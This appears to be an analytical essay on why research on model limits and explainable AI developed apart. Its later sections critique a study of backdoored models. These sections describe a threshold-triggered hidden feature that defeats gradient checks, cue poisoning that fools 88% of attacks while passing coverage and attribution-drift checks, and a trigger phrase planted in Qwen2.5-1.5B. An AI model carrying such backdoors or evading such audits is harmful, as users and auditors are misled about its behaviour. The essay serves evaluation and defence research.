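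In machine learning, research on limits and research on explanations have mostly developed apart. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its comments on NIST's draft principles that researchers had long worked on knowledge limits, but seldom under that name and "not as a single subfield". It listed work on measuring uncertainty, detecting distribution shift and out-of-distribution inputs, and reasoning in an open world, where not every category is known in advance. It supported NIST's plan to treat these as one concept within explainable AI, because a single concept would help developers communicate a system's limits.

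Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, count five research literatures that "rarely speak to one another". Four deal with shifted data, scarce data, deliberate attacks and uncertain predictions, and the fifth is explainable AI. They propose a way to unite these fields, so they have a reason to stress the divisions, but other evidence supports their claim. Artelt and colleagues wrote as late as 2022 that nobody had considered how to explain a system's refusal to answer.

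### Why the fields separated

Limits and explanations may be studied apart partly because researchers who study limits ask whether a system should answer, while those who study explanations ask why it gave a particular answer. There must be other reasons too, because chemists ask both questions and put them on one checklist.

The two subjects are more plausibly studied apart because their measures differ. Researchers can report AUROC for a detector, or coverage for a method that gives a set of possible answers. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer. Research on explanations uses other measures and is itself divided. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) describes machine learning researchers who try to make explanations faithful to the model, and human–computer interaction researchers who study whether people can use them. Researchers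 can do well on any of these measures without working on the other subject. A detector can have a perfect AUROC without giving any reason for its alarms, and an accurate explanation of why the toy program called a sheep a dog would get a perfect score for fidelity. A chemical assessor, by contrast, has to consider both the domain and the mechanism before accepting a prediction.

The fields also serve different audiences. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that explainable AI became an organised field through a 2016 programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme's central aim was users' trust. An engineer who designs an automatic shutdown has no user to persuade. But users' trust ought to depend on a system's limits, so this aim could just as easily have brought the two fields together. The paper also finds no agreement on whom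 explainable AI is for, since some projects serve end users, others developers and others regulators.

A better reason is that most explanations concern one output of a finished model. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, classify explanations in three ways:

| Dimension | Narrower kind | Broader kind |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Post-hoc rationalisation: an account from outside the process that made the decision | Introspective: an account drawn from that process |
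| Depth | Attribute: how the model used the input | Model: how training data and background knowledge produced the model |
| Scope | Justification: a particular decision or group of decisions | Teaching: how the model behaves more generally |

Sheh and Monteath call explanations of how a model arose from its training "largely forgotten", along with explanations that teach people about a model's general behaviour. These two kinds are the most likely to reveal a limit. For the sheep, an attribute explanation attributes the answer entirely to weight. An explanation of the model could add that no animal in the training set weighed more than 30 kg, so the user would know not to trust the answer. Their own example is a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know how the training led to this, because that might show where else the system will fail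 in the same way.

Explanations from outside the process also have limits. Sheh and Monteath point out that such an explanation may match the model only in some situations, and that generally the only way to find where it fails is to keep testing it. The user may be unable to tell which kind of explanation the system is giving.

The paper dates from 2018 and discusses the DARPA programme as current work, so its complaint probably describes the field's early years better than the present. Researchers now trace models' behaviour to their training data, but Zhang, Han and colleagues found that they work largely apart from those who study attributions. As a result, explanations of single answers still seldom include information about what the model learned from.

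Chemistry had practical advantages for studying limits and explanations together. One data set that Sahigara and colleagues used had 473 chemicals, few enough for a person to look through for similar ones, and chemical descriptors often have a physical meaning. A person can't search millions of photographs this way, and a single pixel doesn't correspond to a mechanism.

### Limits and explanations in European law

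The law doesn't seem to have caused the separation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful" information about the logic of certain automated decisions and their expected consequences. Legal scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, and Nannini and colleagues criticise the wording for leaving unclear what kind of explanation is enough. The regulation also doesn't specifically require a company to say where its system becomes unreliable.

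The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act covered both subjects in Article 13, which required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users and to come with instructions covering their capabilities and the limits of their performance. Lawmakers revised the draft several times, so it shows how the Commission first approached the problem, not the law now in force. Covering both subjects in one article also doesn't ensure that users see the two kinds of information together. There may be a warning in a scanner's manual that it is unreliable for children, while the screen shows a heatmap for a child's scan without any warning.

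### Two models that pass the same tests

Shakhovska and colleagues argue that developers have to check a model's reasons as well as its answers, and they offer a mathematical proof. It imagines a reliable model A and a compromised model B. Their scores differ only by one feature, v:

score of B = score of A + W · v

where W is a large weight. In all the test data, v is zero. The models therefore give identical answers in every test, and have the same accuracy, calibration and coverage. When v becomes 1 in use, B's score jumps by W and many of its answers change. Nobody could have predicted this from the test results alone. The feature might be a sensor that stays silent under normal conditions, or a trigger word that an attacker planted in the training data.

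A gradient-based explanation can distinguish the models. The gradient measures how much the score would change if v changed slightly, and for B it equals W even where v is zero. In a simulation with W = 8, both models were 82.4% accurate in testing. In use, B's accuracy fell to 40.9%, while A's did not change. The models were still hard to tell apart by their answers when v varied slightly in the test data instead of being exactly zero.

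The first half of the argument is sound, and it resembles the case of the two thermometers, whose four formulas agreed on all the real data. The second half depends on the form of the hidden feature. Suppose a third model, C, responds to v only above a threshold of 0.5:

| Model | Extra score at v = 0 | Gradient at v = 0 | Extra score at v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: A + 8v | 0 | 8 | 8 |
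| C: A + 16 · max(0, v − 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 8 |

C is as dangerous as B, but its gradient at zero is the same as A's. An explanation computed on the test data would not show the difference, and neither does the accuracy score.

The formal proof averages gradients over a separate set of reference inputs in which every feature varies. If some of those inputs have v above 0.5, the gradient reveals the problem in C. But C's scores also differ from A's on exactly those inputs, so a tester could find the problem by running the model on them, without computing a gradient.

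Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a model against such failures before use without access to its internal workings. That follows only if testers are restricted to data like the original test set. A customer who can choose the inputs and see the scores could set v to 0.1 and see B's score rise by 0.8. Internal access still helps when there are thousands of features, because an auditor can read all the weights of a linear model but might never think to try the trigger word.

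### The competence envelope in practice

The researchers combine the two checks in what they call a competence envelope, the set of operating conditions under which a model's predictions and its explanations both pass. Their check on predictions requires coverage of at least 0.88. Their check on explanations compares the model's overall pattern of attributions with a trusted reference pattern:

S = 1 − cosine similarity between the two patterns

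S has to stay at or below 0.20. This check is called explanation fidelity, but it measures whether the basis for the model's outputs has changed. An attribution can describe a compromised model perfectly and still fail the check because the model no longer resembles the reference. The check also requires a trustworthy reference, which the engineer with one model and an unknown shortcut doesn't have.

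In the main experiment, simple models used the text of 30,066 Telegram messages about war to predict which ones people would forward most. A model trained on 2,400 messages from January had a coverage of 0.93 that month and 0.82 in May. S rose from 0.13 with 4,000 training messages to 0.33 with 300. The researchers conclude that the two checks catch different problems, since coverage responds to drift over time and S to scarce data.

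This evidence is weaker than it looks. S could not have responded to drift. It was identical in every month because it depends on the weights of the model trained in January, which don't change when new messages arrive. Scarce data barely affected coverage, but an ordinary accuracy score would have revealed the problem, because January accuracy fell from 86.7% with 4,000 training messages to 72.4% with 300.

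The test most relevant to the theorem was a simulated attack. The researchers added a rare cue to some of the widely forwarded training messages, then added the same cue to unpopular messages to see whether the model would classify them as popular.

| Share of popular training messages with the cue | Accuracy | Coverage | S (limit 0.20) | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 0.899 | 0.098 | 27.9% |
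| 15% | 75.2% | 0.894 | 0.105 | 66.1% |
| 35% | 78.5% | 0.896 | 0.120 | 76.8% |
| 60% | 82.3% | 0.893 | 0.150 | 84.1% |
| 80% | 89.3% | 0.899 | 0.177 | 88.4% |

Accuracy rose as the attack got stronger, because the cue was also in the validation messages and made them easier to classify. Coverage barely changed, but S rose steadily, which supports the claim that attributions contain information the other two measures lack. However, S never reached the limit of 0.20, so a model the attacker could fool 88% of the time would have passed both checks. At 15%, the success rate had more than doubled while S had hardly changed. A developer who looked at individual features could have done better, since half of the 20 largest increases in attribution involved the cue.

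The researchers also planted a trigger phrase in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The attack worked 99% of the time once a fifth of one class's training messages contained the phrase, and coverage on clean messages stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. The explanations didn't reveal the trigger either, because the researchers computed them on messages that didn't contain it. They report this as a limit of the method. The language model's attributions were also so unstable that S was at or above the limit in the tests of training-set size, where nobody had planted a trigger. A developer therefore can't learn much about a compromised model from this check.

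Some of the more practical results depend little on explanations. When the system answered only the 70% of Telegram messages with the lowest estimated risk, its error rate fell from 29% to 23%. Explanations added almost nothing to predictions of the Telegram model's error, raising the share of variation explained from 0.748 to 0.755. They added more for a similar model of Reddit posts, where the share rose from 0.57 to 0.67.

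In another test, a system combined the text of Reddit posts with data about the author and community. When the researchers corrupted the text, weighting each source by the model's confidence left the error at 45%, no better than a plain average, because the model's confidence in the corrupted text stayed high. Another method, which used no explanations, gave less weight to a source whose data had drifted. It cut the error to 31% but raised the error on uncorrupted posts from 23% to 25%.

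### Checking answers or checking reasons

Afroogh and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They want domain experts to certify AI systems by testing their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of explaining the systems to users afterwards. They argue that most such explanations come from a second, approximate model. If that model matched the original exactly and people could understand it, the original would not have been a black box, so any explanation of a true black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would still have developers study a model's internal mechanism as a technical tool.

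Their objection doesn't apply to the Telegram model, whose attributions are exact because it is a weighted sum, but it applies much better to the language model, whose explanations were unstable and missed the attack. The separation theorem is a fair objection to certifying a system by its answers on familiar cases. It is a weaker objection when experts also choose unfamiliar cases, as a chemical assessor does when checking a model against similar substances outside its training set.
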